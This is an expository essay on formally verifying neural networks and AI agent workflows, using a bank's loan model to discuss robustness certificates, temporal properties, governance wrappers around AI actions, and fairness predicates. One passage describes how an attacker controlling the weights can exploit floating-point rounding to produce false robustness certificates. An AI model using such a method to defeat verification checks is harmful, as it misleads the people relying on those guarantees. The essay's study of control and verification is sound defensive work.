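A bank would normally train its network in a Python library such as PyTorch, export it to a file, and give the file to a separate verifier. Each conversion can change what the network computes. For example, two programs may pad the edges of an image differently. The verifier can then produce a valid guarantee about a network that differs from the one the bank runs.

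*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap by defining the network once, in Lean. Its library turns the definition into a graph of basic operations, each using the results of earlier ones, and gives the graph a single mathematical meaning. The library uses this same graph to run the network, compute the gradients for training, and bound the outputs. The paper proves that the translation into a graph preserves meaning for a restricted class of programs, but not yet for every program a user might write.

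Good bounds are hard to find but fairly easy to check, so TorchLean lets outside software find them and write them to a file called a certificate. A Lean program then goes through the graph, recomputes the bounds at each operation from the ones before it, and rejects the certificate if they don't match. Similarly, `omega` finds a proof and Lean's kernel checks it.

The networks in the published tests are small. One is an affine classifier for 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of the 360 as robust at ε = 0.02, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds each. On 30 problems about a larger digit network from a verification competition, interval bounds in Lean certified none and CROWN certified 6. An outside solver verified 13, but George and colleagues trust its results only after the Lean checker has replayed them.

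"Verified" can thus mean several things, and TorchLean's developers are careful to separate them:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds contain the true values, for supported operations | Proved in Lean |
| A particular certificate follows the rules | Checked by running a Lean program |
| Lean's definition of 32-bit arithmetic agrees with "calculate exactly, then round", barring overflow | Proved in Lean |
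| The processor or graphics chip follows that definition | Assumed |

The arithmetic needs this much attention because computers store most fractions only approximately. Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers are fast, but the kernel cannot reason about them. TorchLean therefore adds its own bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit arithmetic, which the kernel can reason about, but it is extremely slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the Lean definition. The competition problems above used Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers.

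According to *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean's current documentation, an accepted certificate guarantees a property of the network only if the checker is proved sound. A Lean proof also needs kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate. The library can now prove bounds on the rounding error of many operations. It can also import models from Python, but its checks on an imported graph do not prove that the graph matches the Python program.

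### A precise language for the question

Most verifiers are not written in Lean, and they need a common way to receive questions. For several years they have used a format called VNN-LIB, in which the author describes a counterexample and the solver looks for one. Here is the loan example at ε = 0.4 in the new version of the format, without its opening version line:

```text
(declare-network loan
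  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.4))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.9))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

An applicant satisfies the query if both figures are within 0.4 of (1, 0.5) and the score is zero or less. No such applicant exists, so the right answer is "unsatisfiable", which means the approval is robust. If the ranges are widened to 0.6, the applicant at (0.4, 1.1) satisfies the query.

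*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists serious problems with the first version of VNN-LIB. It had no official grammar, so solvers adopted incompatible variants. It also didn't define the mathematical meaning of a query, so it was impossible to prove that a solver answered queries correctly. The networks came as ONNX files, and ONNX has no formal semantics either. A working group set out in 2024 to write a formal semantics for part of ONNX, but it had announced no release date by the time of the paper.

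Roy and colleagues work around the missing ONNX semantics by making the semantics a parameter. They specify what any network format must supply, including its number types and a function that gives each network's mathematical meaning, and call this a network theory. They define the meaning of a query in terms of the network theory, and formalise the whole standard in Agda. This makes the query language precise, but somebody still has to define what an ONNX file means before a proof can apply to the actual network.

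The new version can also express global properties, because a query can declare the same network twice with separate inputs. For example, an author can write a query for any two applicants who are within ε of each other and get opposite decisions. If the program has only two answers, such a pair will nearly always exist, for Meiburg's reason, but the query makes sense for the version of the program in which an employee decides the borderline cases.

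Queries must now also state which type of number they use. Many solvers treat networks as if they calculated with exact real numbers, and a strict standard would have excluded those solvers. Roy and colleagues allow this treatment if the person writing the query specifies `real`, as in the query above, and so accepts that the answer may be wrong about the network as it runs. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as readers of the result also know which type the query uses.

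### When rounding breaks a guarantee

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests how much the difference between real numbers and computer arithmetic matters, using a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The certifier calculates a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the winning score and each rival, and certifies an input if every gap is larger than its constant times ε. It does its own arithmetic exactly, with fractions, but its proof assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact too.

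Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested. In each case, the certifier had declared an image robust at a radius that included another image the network classified differently. These radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. At commonly used radii, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

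Murray then acted as an attacker who controls the network's weights. The attack adds a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic, the two changes practically cancel. But a 32-bit floating-point number has only about seven significant digits, so adding 0.01 to 1,000,000 gives 1,000,000, and subtracting the million gives 0. The attack made the rounding errors roughly a million times larger.

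The altered digit classifier still got 98.33% of test images right, down from 98.40%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a distance of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. Similar attacks on the other two classifiers, which recognise clothing and everyday objects, produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The search could have missed some, so the true numbers may be higher. This might reasonably worry a bank that buys its network from an outside supplier.

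Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant would not fix the problem. Murray instead bounds how far the rounded outputs can differ from the exact ones anywhere within ε of the input, and requires the gap between scores to cover that difference as well. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted, and still takes only milliseconds per input. The extra requirement eliminates few certificates on most of the networks.

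Murray proved the theory in Rocq, with a few axioms about standard facts of matrix algebra. The certifier used in the experiments is a separate, unverified Python program, so the proof does not cover the code that ran. Murray openly acknowledges this gap, which is much smaller than the gap between a proof and the running network that the work addresses.

### Close inputs and correct answers

Even if the bank proves that its network, exactly as it runs, gives one applicant the same decision as everyone within distance ε, the proof's usefulness depends on how distance is measured. An applicant's record contains income in pounds and perhaps a count of missed payments. A first missed payment changes the record by 1 and a £400 difference in income changes it by 400, but the missed payment matters far more to a lender. The bank can rescale the figures, but the scales then become part of the specification,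 and someone has to justify them.

Rescaling leaves some problems unsolved. An applicant who moves a debt from a credit card to an overdraft may change two entries by thousands of pounds while owing the same amount. Most people would want the decision to stay the same, but the two records are far apart. The region within ε also includes combinations of figures that no real person could have, and a network may fail the test only because of them. If the record stores sex as 0 or 1, a proof with ε = 0.4 does not cover any comparison between a man and a woman, so R1 gives no assurance about R3.

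Robustness is also independent of whether the decision is correct. A program that refuses every applicant is perfectly robust. If the network wrongly refuses one applicant, a robustness proof shows that it also refuses all similar applicants. TorchLean's *Why Verification Matters* treats accuracy, robustness, correct compilation and floating-point error as different properties that need different theorems.

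Researchers can partly make up for this by reporting how often both properties hold. Murray measures the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified, which is possible because the images come with correct labels. The bank has no such label for a new applicant, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

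## Properties of what an AI agent does over time

To state R2, that no refusal takes effect before a review, the system model has to represent what happens around the function `decideLoan`: applications arrive, employees review them and letters go out. A history is the sequence of events that one run of the system produces. In Lean, the bank could begin by listing the kinds of event:

```lean
inductive Event where
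  | applied  (a : Nat)
  | reviewed (a : Nat)
  | approved (a : Nat)
  | refused  (a : Nat)
  | idle
```

Each event except `idle`, which marks a moment when nothing happens, includes the number of the application it concerns. A finite history is a list of events. The bank also has to decide when a `refused` event occurs. R2 is about refusals taking effect, so the event should occur when the letter goes out, not when the program outputs "refuse".

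### One review for everybody

A first attempt at R2 might be "some review occurs before any refusal":

```lean
def someReviewFirst (h : List Event) : Prop :=
  ∀ (i a : Nat), h[i]? = some (.refused a) →
    ∃ j < i, ∃ b, h[j]? = some (.reviewed b)
```

Here `h[i]?` is the event at position `i`, if there is one. The predicate requires that whenever a refusal occurs at position `i`, a review occurs at some earlier position `j`. Now take this history:

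applied 1, applied 2, reviewed 1, refused 1, refused 2

Nobody reviewed application 2, but the history satisfies the predicate because the review of application 1 comes before both refusals. However long the system runs, one review at the start would be enough to satisfy the predicate for every later refusal.

The repair is to require a review with the same number as the refusal:

```lean
def reviewedFirst (h : List Event) : Prop :=
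  ∀ (i a : Nat), h[i]? = some (.refused a) →
    ∃ j < i, h[j]? = some (.reviewed a)
```

This version is false for the history above. The numbers also need to identify applications, not people, because otherwise a review of someone's application two years ago would count as the review for a refusal today.

An equivalent definition goes through the history one event at a time and keeps a list, `seen`, of the applications reviewed so far:

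```lean
def okFrom : List Nat → List Event → Prop
  | _,    []               => True
  | seen, .reviewed a :: h => okFrom (a :: seen) h
  | seen, .refused a :: h  => a ∈ seen ∧ okFrom seen h
  | seen, _ :: h           => okFrom seen h
```

A history satisfies R2 exactly when `okFrom [] h` holds. A system satisfies R2 if the component that sends the letters keeps the same list and sends a refusal only if the application is on it. The proof is a short induction and, as with the guard around `step`, doesn't depend on how the neural network reaches its decisions.

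### Safety and liveness

R2 is a safety property, meaning it requires that something never happen. If a history violates a safety property, it does so within finitely many events, and no later event can undo the violation. An auditor who finds `refused 2` in the log with no earlier `reviewed 2` therefore knows that R2 was violated without reading the rest.

A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. The bank's customers would want one of these too:

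```lean
def eventuallyDecided (h : Nat → Event) : Prop :=
  ∀ (i a : Nat), h i = .applied a →
    ∃ j > i, h j = .approved a ∨ h j = .refused a
```

The history is now an infinite sequence, with `idle` filling any moments after the system stops. No finite log can violate this property, because the decision could still come later, so it is a weak guarantee for someone waiting for a mortgage decision. A regulator would probably prefer "within 30 days", which is a safety property again, since the auditor can see on day 31 that the bank has missed the deadline.

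A system can usually satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, so safety properties need to be paired with liveness properties. For example, a loan system that never answers anyone satisfies `reviewedFirst`. Adding `eventuallyDecided` excludes that system, but a program that approves everyone immediately still satisfies both properties.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Their result does not apply to R3, which compares two runs.

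### A catalogue for AI agents

Engineers often write such properties in temporal logic, which has short symbols for "always" and "eventually". Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, give a catalogue for systems in which a host agent takes a user's request, splits it into subtasks and hands these to other agents and tools. It has 16 properties of the host agent and 14 of the life cycle of a single subtask. Three examples, slightly simplified:

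| Property | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Every request eventually gets a response | AG(request → AF response) | Liveness |
| A subtask becomes "completed" only from "in progress" | AG(completed → previously in progress) | Safety |
| The host agent can reach a state in which it replies | EF response | Reachability |

AG means "at every point of every possible run", AF means "eventually, on every run from here", and EF means "eventually, on at least one run from here".

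The first formula has the same weakness as `someReviewFirst`. If two requests arrive and the host agent then responds only to the second, the formula still holds, because that response comes after both requests. Allegrini and colleagues presumably intend each request to get its own response, since the model pairs them that way, but the formula does not require it. They also describe the third property as meaning that it is "always possible" for the host agent to reply. The formula requires only that some run from the starting state leads to a reply, whereas "always possible" would be AG EF response.

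Two further properties together conflict with the life cycle. One requires every subtask in a plan to start eventually, and the other lets a subtask start only when everything it depends on has completed. But the life cycle also allows a subtask to end permanently in an error state. Suppose a bank's agent must fetch a credit record before it scores an applicant, and the fetch fails permanently. The second property then forbids scoring from ever starting, while the first requires it to start. Both properties can hold only if no subtask that others depend on ever fails permanently, which is hard to guarantee in a system that uses the internet.

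These are easy mistakes to make, and somebody who tried to prove the properties of a real system would soon discover them.

### From one recorded history to every history

Temporal formulas are usually checked with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system model can reach. The number of combined states grows very quickly as agents are added. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, suggest proof assistants as a more flexible alternative. Their example is a marketplace where a trusted mediator moves items and money between buyers and sellers. They wrote it in Soda, a language that translates into Scala for running and partly into Lean for proofs.

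Mendez and Kampik wanted to show that no change to an item creates or destroys items or accounts. They proved that replacing one entry in a list leaves the list's length unchanged. This does not show that sales are correct, because the list has the same length even if the item goes to the wrong buyer. The theorem also does not address the order of events, and the Lean proofs do not cover the library that passes messages between agents. Mendez and Kampik deliberately chose a minimal example, partly to show how much effort it takes to prove even simple facts, and they conclude that the approach needs more work before it is useful to software engineers.

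A follow-up paper, *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026), comes closer to R2. It represents a history as alternating states and sets of actions, and checks each step against a list of rules. One kind of rule forbids an action in certain states, so the bank could write that "application 2 is unreviewed" inhibits "refuse application 2". Since each rule applies to only one step, the state has to record whether a review has happened, as `seen` does in `okFrom`. The check always finishes, but it covers only the history it receives, whereas a proof about the system would cover every history the system can produce.

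### A proof about an AI workflow product

The main published proof of that kind is by McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*. It concerns Mashin, a system for running workflows that combine language models with databases, files and web services. The Rocq development has about 12,000 lines and 454 theorems, none of them left unproved. McCann belongs to Mashin, Inc., so this is a company's account of its own product. The proofs are public, and outsiders can run them. (The company's GitHub page, mashin-live, lists 548 theorems, perhaps because it describes a different version.)

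A Mashin program can act on the outside world only by issuing directives, such as "call this language model" or "send this web request", which an interpreter carries out. McCann's governance operator, `Gov`, wraps the interpreter and runs four checks on each directive, including one for trust and one for permission. If all four pass, it carries out the directive and then performs three more governance steps, including recording what happened. If any check fails, the interpreter enters an endless silent loop, so neither that directive nor anything after it takes place.

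What a program does next can depend on the response it gets, so McCann represents its behaviour as a tree with a branch for every possible response. A history is one path through the tree. The predicate `gov_safe` applies to a tree and a flag, which is either true or false. It has four constructors, which are the rules for showing that a tree is safe:

1. A program that has finished is safe, whatever the flag.
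2. A silent step is safe if the rest of the tree is safe with the same flag.
3. A check is safe if the rest of the tree is safe with the flag set to true, for either answer to the check.
4. An outside effect is safe only if the flag is already true, and the rest of the tree is safe with the flag still true, for every possible response.

No rule covers an outside effect when the flag is false, so a tree that contains such an effect is not safe. The definition is coinductive, so an infinite tree counts as safe if the rules can be applied forever without getting stuck. An ordinary inductive definition would require every path to end, but an AI agent may run indefinitely.

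McCann then proves a lemma that `gov_safe` rejects a tree that begins with an outside effect while the flag is false. He calls the proof's three lines the most important in the development, because satisfying a predicate that accepts everything proves nothing. Proving such a lemma is good practice. LeanVerifier's first definition of robustness needed the opposite kind of lemma, showing that at least one useful classifier satisfies it.

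The main theorem is that for any program `t`, any underlying interpreter `h` and either value `b` of the flag, running the program through the wrapped interpreter is safe:

```text
gov_safe b (interp (Gov h) t)
```

The theorem's proof takes 213 lines. It covers workflows that nobody has written yet, because programs in the model can affect the outside world only through the wrapper. People who write a new workflow therefore have nothing further to prove.

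### What the predicate commits to

When the flag starts as false, `gov_safe` requires only that, on every path, a check comes before the first outside effect. Rule 3 sets the flag to true even if the check returns no, and no rule sets it back to false. A system that runs one check and then sends a thousand letters therefore satisfies the predicate, as does a system that sends a letter after the check returns no. Unlike `okFrom`, which keeps a list of everything reviewed so far, `gov_safe` keeps a single flag, so it has the same form as "some review occurs before any refusal".

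Mashin's interpreter does neither of these things, but that is because McCann defined `Gov` to run fresh checks for each directive and loop forever when one fails. He also proves separately, for a Rocq specification of the interpreter, that a denied directive causes no outside effect. The whole development therefore proves more than its central predicate requires.

A companion paper, McCann (2026), in *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution*, gives a stricter definition under the same name. There the flag takes the value of the check's answer and goes back to false after every outside effect. The paper also defines a "well-governed" finite history, in which at least one passing check comes before each effect. The three definitions disagree about simple cases:

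| Definition | A check fails, then an effect occurs | One check passes, then two effects occur |
|---|---|---|
| `gov_safe`, first paper | Accepted | Accepted |
| Well-governed history | Rejected | Accepted |
| `gov_safe`, companion paper | Rejected | Rejected |

The difference affects the main theorem. The proof in the first paper explicitly allows an interpreter to perform several outside effects for one directive after a single round of checks. Under the stricter definition, the flag would be false at the second effect and the theorem would fail. The companion paper nevertheless cites the theorem as holding for any interpreter. Anyone relying on the theorem should check which definition the Rocq files contain.

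Even the strictest of the three definitions would not express R2, because a check event in the model records the name of a stage, such as "permission check", but not the action being checked. The events would need something like an application number to tie each refusal to its own review.

An endless silent loop also satisfies `gov_safe`, since rule 2 applies forever. McCann (2026) proves this in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* and acknowledges that denial trades liveness for safety. A wrapper that refused every directive would satisfy the predicate. In the model, if one program handled the bank's applications in turn, a single failed check would also leave every later applicant without an answer. The real system detects such a denial with a timeout.

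The same paper proves that when every check passes, the wrapped program gives the same results as the unwrapped one. This rules out wrappers that corrupt permitted work, but it would still hold if the checks never passed. A companion liveness property might require that every permitted directive eventually gets an answer. To prove that, the bank would have to assume that language model providers and credit agencies eventually respond, which Allegrini and colleagues list as separate properties in their catalogue.

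### Testing the model against the running system

A theorem about `Gov` applies to Mashin only if the real software behaves like the model. McCann tested whether it does. He wrote a Rocq specification of how the software decides whether to permit a directive, then translated it by hand into a short reference program in Elixir, the language Mashin is written in. He ran random sequences of directives through both the reference program and Mashin. He tested seven properties on more than 10,000 inputs each, and reports no disagreements after fixing one bug.

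That bug appeared on the 188th input, a directive to run a command on the computer. The specification permitted the command, but the product denied it. One part of the product used the name `compute.exec` for the necessary permission, while the product's list of permissions contained only `compute.code.execute`. Each part worked correctly on its own, so ordinary tests had missed the mismatch.

Finding this bug shows that comparing software with a formal specification is useful. However, the proof of `gov_safe` could never have revealed it, because wrongly refusing to act is always safe.

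The paper is inconsistent about what the tests covered. The testing section describes a comparison with the running system, but the list of limitations describes one between the Rocq model and the reference program, "not the BEAM runtime directly" (BEAM is the virtual machine that runs Elixir). McCann also likens the method to the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is too generous because seL4's developers proved in Isabelle that the kernel's C code meets its specification. Part of Mashin's permission code is translated automatically from Rocq, which narrows the gap, but the code connecting it to the rest of the product is unverified.

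### Events and their content

All these predicates are about typed events, so they can distinguish only what the event types distinguish. In the bank's model, `reviewed 2` is the same event whether an employee spent an hour on the file or clicked a button after two seconds. If a branch manager refuses somebody over the phone, no event occurs in the model. McCann's theorems likewise assume that every effect passes through the event types.

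The bank could record the reviewer's name, the time spent and the documents opened in each `reviewed` event. R2 could then require that the review lasted at least ten minutes and that the payslips were opened. These would still be proxies for care, with the usual questions of construct validity, since an employee can open the payslips without reading them.

To require that the review was careful, the predicate needs some component that makes the judgement:

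```lean
∀ (i a : Nat), h[i]? = some (.refused a) →
  ∃ j < i, ∃ r, h[j]? = some (.reviewed a r) ∧ careful r = true
```

Here each `reviewed` event also carries a record `r` of the review, and `careful` might check for a supervisor's signature or use a language model to read the reviewer's notes. The bank can prove that no refusal goes out until `careful` has returned true. The proof would still hold if `careful` returned true for everything, because it doesn't depend on how `careful` reaches its answer. Specifying "the chatbot's message was honest" would likewise require somebody to supply a function from messages to true or false.

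The published work has the same limit. McCann's theorems do not cover whether a language model's output is harmful, biased or false, and his formal model allows a language model to return any response. In the catalogue by Allegrini and colleagues, one safety property lets the host agent call an outside agent or tool only after a validation module has approved it. The module is supposed to assess the tool's behaviour, which is probably the hardest part of validation, but for the formal analysis they assume that the module exists and works correctly.

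## Fairness criteria written as predicates

R3 (the decision ignores the applicant's sex) and R4 (the program approves men and women at equal rates) are both attempts to define fair lending. Each is a fairness criterion, a formal condition proposed as all or part of a definition of fair treatment. Researchers have proposed dozens, and de Raaij (2026) observes in the Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* that the field has not settled on any of them as the right one.

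The main criteria are all short in Lean. They differ in what somebody has to supply besides the program:

| Criterion | Requirement | Added inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness (R3) | Changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision | None |
| Individual fairness | Similar applicants get similar treatment | A similarity measure |
| Demographic parity (R4) | Both groups are approved at the same rate | A population model |
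| Equalised odds | The program is right and wrong equally often in both groups | A population model and true outcomes |
| Calibration | A predicted chance of repayment is accurate in both groups | A population model and true outcomes |
| Counterfactual fairness | The decision would be the same if the applicant had been of the other sex | A causal model |

Disputed assumptions enter through the added inputs. Two people can agree on every output of the program and still disagree about which applicants are similar, who will apply next year, or how a woman's life would have gone if she had been a man.

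### Blindness

To state R3, it helps to group everything in the application except sex under one heading, `figures`:

```lean
structure Applicant where
  figures : Figures
  sex     : Sex

def blind (f : Applicant → Decision) : Prop :=
  ∀ (a : Applicant) (s : Sex), f { a with sex := s } = f a
```

The expression `{ a with sex := s }` is a copy of the record `a` with the sex field replaced by `s`. The predicate requires the program to give every applicant the same result as a copy who differs only in sex. A violation consists of two runs with different results, so a single run cannot violate the predicate. Computer scientists call such properties hyperproperties.

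A blind program can approve some applicants and refuse others, even though the definition looks a little like `robustEverywhere`, which only constant programs satisfy. `robustEverywhere` excludes all other programs because small changes in income can add up to a large one. Changing the sex entry never alters the income, so a blind program can still base its decision on income.

The easiest way to get a blind program is to give it only the figures, and the proof is then very short:

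```lean
theorem blind_of_figures (g : Figures → Decision) :
    blind (fun a => g a.figures) := by
  intro a s
  rfl
```

Computer security researchers studied blindness, under the name noninterference, long before anyone applied it to lending. A program is noninterfering if changing a secret input, such as a password, never changes what an outsider can observe. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Teuber and Beckert (2023) treat the protected attribute as the secret, so they can check fairness with existing security tools.

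One example is the program that the German government publishes for calculating wage tax. Religion should not affect the wage tax, but it can't simply be removed from the inputs because the program also calculates church tax. The program has about 1,500 lines and 35 inputs, too many to test every combination. Joana, an automatic tool, showed that religion had no influence on the wage tax in any version from 2015 to 2023.

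A lender sometimes has a reason to let a protected attribute affect the decision. Teuber and Beckert's example is a bank that requires a higher credit score from people near retirement, to ensure they can repay in time. They weaken the predicate with a function that sorts applicants into classes, and require equal decisions only when changing the attribute leaves the class unchanged. An auditor can then read exactly what the exception is, though whether it is justified is still open to argument.

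Blindness is much harder to prove for a neural network that receives the protected attribute. Zhang and Sun (2025), who call the property individual fairness, report in *Correct-By-Construction* that the automatic verifier Fairify examined 25 commonly used classifiers. It found violations in 19 and reached no answer on the other six.

Zhang and Sun instead start with a blind network and try to keep it blind during training. A network whose weights are all zero is blind because it gives everyone the same answer, but it hardly learns. They therefore start with small random weights and use Fairify to verify that the network is blind, which took 2 to 38 minutes on their six datasets. During training, they randomly replace the protected attribute in some records, at a rate chosen so that its influence on the weights cancels out on average.

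On data about law students, changing the recorded gender altered an ordinary network's prediction for more than 74% of the people in the test set. It altered none of the predictions of Zhang and Sun's network, which was almost as accurate (84.40% against 84.41%). The drop in accuracy was larger on data about reoffending, from 72.5% to 67.8%.

Zhang and Sun call the trained networks provably fair, which seems too strong. Their main theorem shows only that a network is "expected" to remain fair after an update, and its proof relies on averages and a linear approximation. Fairify verified only the starting networks. Zhang and Sun's comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative, a network that never receives the protected attribute, for which the two-line proof above establishes fairness.

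### A proxy for the missing attribute

A blind program can still treat men and women differently. Suppose the bank adds postcode to the figures, in a town where one postcode contains an army barracks and the other a nursing college. Of the applicants, 80 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women live in the barracks postcode. If the program approves everybody from that postcode and nobody else, it approves 80% of the men and 20% of the women. It is still blind, because a woman in the barracks postcode gets the same answer as a man there.

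The postcode is a proxy, information that partly reveals the missing attribute. Postcodes are better known as proxies for race, since men and women mostly live at the same addresses. The bank does not have to choose a proxy deliberately. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) notes that machine learning models often reconstruct a withheld attribute from the remaining ones.

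Blindness does guarantee equal approval rates if the figures are statistically independent of sex. Write G for the sex of a randomly chosen applicant, U for the figures and f for the program. Then

Pr[f(G, U) = approve | G = man] = Pr[f(man, U) = approve] = Pr[f(woman, U) = approve] = Pr[f(G, U) = approve | G = woman].

The first and last steps use independence, and the middle step uses blindness. Teuber and Beckert state this as their first lemma. Their paper has a corrigendum, but this argument is short enough to check by hand. Independence is a claim about the population, and it is rarely true of real applicants because incomes and employment histories differ between men and women. The bank can therefore conclude very little about R4 from blindness alone.

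R4 does not imply R3 either. If the program approved exactly the men from the barracks postcode and the women from the college postcode, it would approve 80% of men and 80% of women, but within each postcode the decision would depend only on sex.

### Individual fairness

Individual fairness extends the idea behind blindness from identical figures to similar ones. It usually applies to a program that may decide partly at random, so let `p a` be the probability that the program approves applicant `a`:

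```lean
def individuallyFair (d : Applicant → Applicant → ℝ)
    (p : Applicant → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b, |p a - p b| ≤ d a b
```

Individual fairness requires that two applicants' chances of approval differ by no more than the distance between them under the similarity measure `d`. If `d` is zero for applicants who differ only in sex, their chances must be equal, so individual fairness implies blindness to sex.

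For a deterministic program, `p` is always 0 or 1, and the criterion has the same problem as `robustEverywhere`. For example, if the distance between two applicants is the difference in their incomes divided by £20,000, any two whose incomes differ by less than £20,000 must get the same decision, so the program has to approve everybody or nobody.

If decisions can be random, the chance of approval could rise steadily from 0 at £20,000 to 1 at £40,000. This satisfies the predicate and still distinguishes between applicants, but the bank would decide about somebody on £30,000 by tossing a coin. Some people might accept that as the fairest way to handle borderline cases, but I suspect many applicants would not.

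The larger problem is choosing `d`. It is unclear which details about individuals it should use, and the law restricts some of them. De Raaij mentions asking people how similar pairs of individuals seem and fitting `d` to the answers, but that would build the respondents' prejudices into the specification. If they think two applicants from different postcodes are very different, the predicate will allow the program to treat them very differently.

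### Equal approval rates

R4 needs a population model. The simplest kind is a list of applicants:

```lean
def rate (f : Applicant → Decision) (pop : List Applicant)
    (s : Sex) : ℚ :=
  let group := pop.filter (·.sex = s)
  (group.filter (f · = .approve)).length / group.length

def parity (f : Applicant → Decision) (pop : List Applicant) : Prop :=
  rate f pop .man = rate f pop .woman
```

The function `rate` divides the number of approved applicants of one sex by the total number of applicants of that sex. The resulting predicate is usually called demographic parity.

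Exact equality is often too strict for a small group of applicants. If three men and four women apply, their approval rates are equal only when all seven are approved or none are. Regulators therefore tend to allow a tolerance. Under its four-fifths rule, a guideline, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can treat a selection rate for a protected group below four-fifths of the majority's rate as evidence of discrimination. If women are the protected group, the predicate becomes `4/5 * rate f pop .man ≤ rate f pop .woman`.

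A population model can also be a small program that generates random applicants. In a hiring example from Bastani and colleagues, the employer's program ignores sex and makes an offer to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years' experience. In the population model, college rank averages 25 for both sexes, with a standard deviation of 10. Experience averages 15 years for men and 10 for women, with a standard deviation of 5. The employer makes offers to about 98% of men and 84% of women, a ratio of 0.86, which passes the four-fifths test. If women's average experience is 8 years instead of 10, the same hiring program makes offers to only 73% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.75, which fails.

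VeriFair, a tool by Bastani and colleagues, uses sampling rather than a proof assistant. It draws random applicants from the population model until the probability of a wrong answer is below a chosen limit. The researchers set the limit at one in ten billion and checked a network with about 16 million parameters in under 12 minutes. VeriFair may run forever if the ratio is exactly 0.8, because no number of samples can distinguish that ratio from one slightly above or below it. Sampling cannot confirm exact parity either, though a proof sometimes can.

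Proofs of parity can be empty in another way. The always-yes classifier that a critic in the *Show HN* thread found in LeanVerifier's fairness theorem approves 100% of every group, so its approval rates are equal whatever the groups are. The theorem is true, but it would be just as true of a bank that had no lending policy at all. (In Lean, even this theorem needs a premise that both men and women apply. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the approval rate of an empty group is 0%.)

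A program that approves everybody is also blind, and it satisfies individual fairness, equalised odds and counterfactual fairness. To exclude it, the bank would have to pair its fairness criterion with a requirement on decision quality, such as a limit on the default rate.

### A Lean proof of the four-fifths rule

An early Lean proof about the four-fifths rule had to deal with randomness directly. Lean functions always give the same output for the same input, so a program that draws random numbers is not a Lean function. One solution is to represent the program by the probability distribution of its results, but then even a short program becomes nested integrals that Lean cannot simplify by calculation.

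In *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020), Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues turn a randomized program into an ordinary function by drawing all the random numbers in advance and passing them in as inputs. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 becomes a function that takes a number u between 0 and 1 and returns heads if u is at most 0.3. The probability of heads is the share of values of u that produce it. Tristan and colleagues wrote a translator that does this automatically for a small programming language and added about 2,500 lines of probability theory to Lean for the proofs.

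Their fairness example, slightly simplified, takes four such numbers:

```lean
noncomputable def nullModel (u₁ u₂ u₃ u₄ : ℝ) : ℕ × ℕ :=
  let θ := u₁
  let φ := 0.8 * θ + (1 - 0.8 * θ) * u₃
  (if u₂ ≤ θ then 1 else 0, if u₄ ≤ φ then 1 else 0)
```

Here θ is the selection rate for the majority group, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and φ is the rate for the minority group, which can be anything from 0.8 × θ to 1. The function returns X and Y, the results for one member of each group, where 1 means selected. Tristan and colleagues prove that

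0.8 · Pr[X = 1] ≤ Pr[Y = 1].

The proof goes as follows.

1. Fix the majority's rate θ at some value t.
2. Imagine a second minority applicant, Y′, who is selected if u₄ ≤ 0.8 × t. The probability of this is exactly 0.8 times the majority's rate.
3. Since φ is never less than 0.8 × t, every value of u₄ that selects Y′ also selects Y. So Y is at least as likely to be selected as Y′.
4. This holds for every t, so it also holds on average.

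Step 3 is where the method helps, because a claim about probabilities has become a claim that one set of numbers contains another.

This function is a null model for a statistical test. It describes how data would look if a selection procedure obeyed the four-fifths rule, and an analyst compares it with a rival model to see which fits the real data better. No employer or bank makes decisions with it. It was built to satisfy the rule, and the proof confirms that it does.

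The final inequality is also a weaker check than it looks. On average, the model selects 50% of the majority and 70% of the minority, so the inequality amounts to 0.4 ≤ 0.7. If a programmer had typed 0.08 instead of 0.8 in the definition of φ, the minority's average rate would have been 52% and the inequality would still have held. Stating the inequality for each t would catch the mistake, because at t = 1 it would require 0.8 ≤ 0.54. Anyone who reuses this work should therefore state the theorem for each value of θ.

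### Criteria that need true outcomes

Demographic parity does not depend on whether the decisions are correct. De Raaij gives an example with two groups of four people, in which two members of each group deserve approval. If a program decides correctly about everyone in the first group and wrongly about everyone in the second, it approves two people in each group and so satisfies parity.

Equalised odds excludes this program. It requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, and also among those who would not:

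```lean
def equalisedOdds (f : Applicant → Decision) (pop : List Applicant)
    (repays : Applicant → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ y : Bool, parity f (pop.filter (repays · = y))
```

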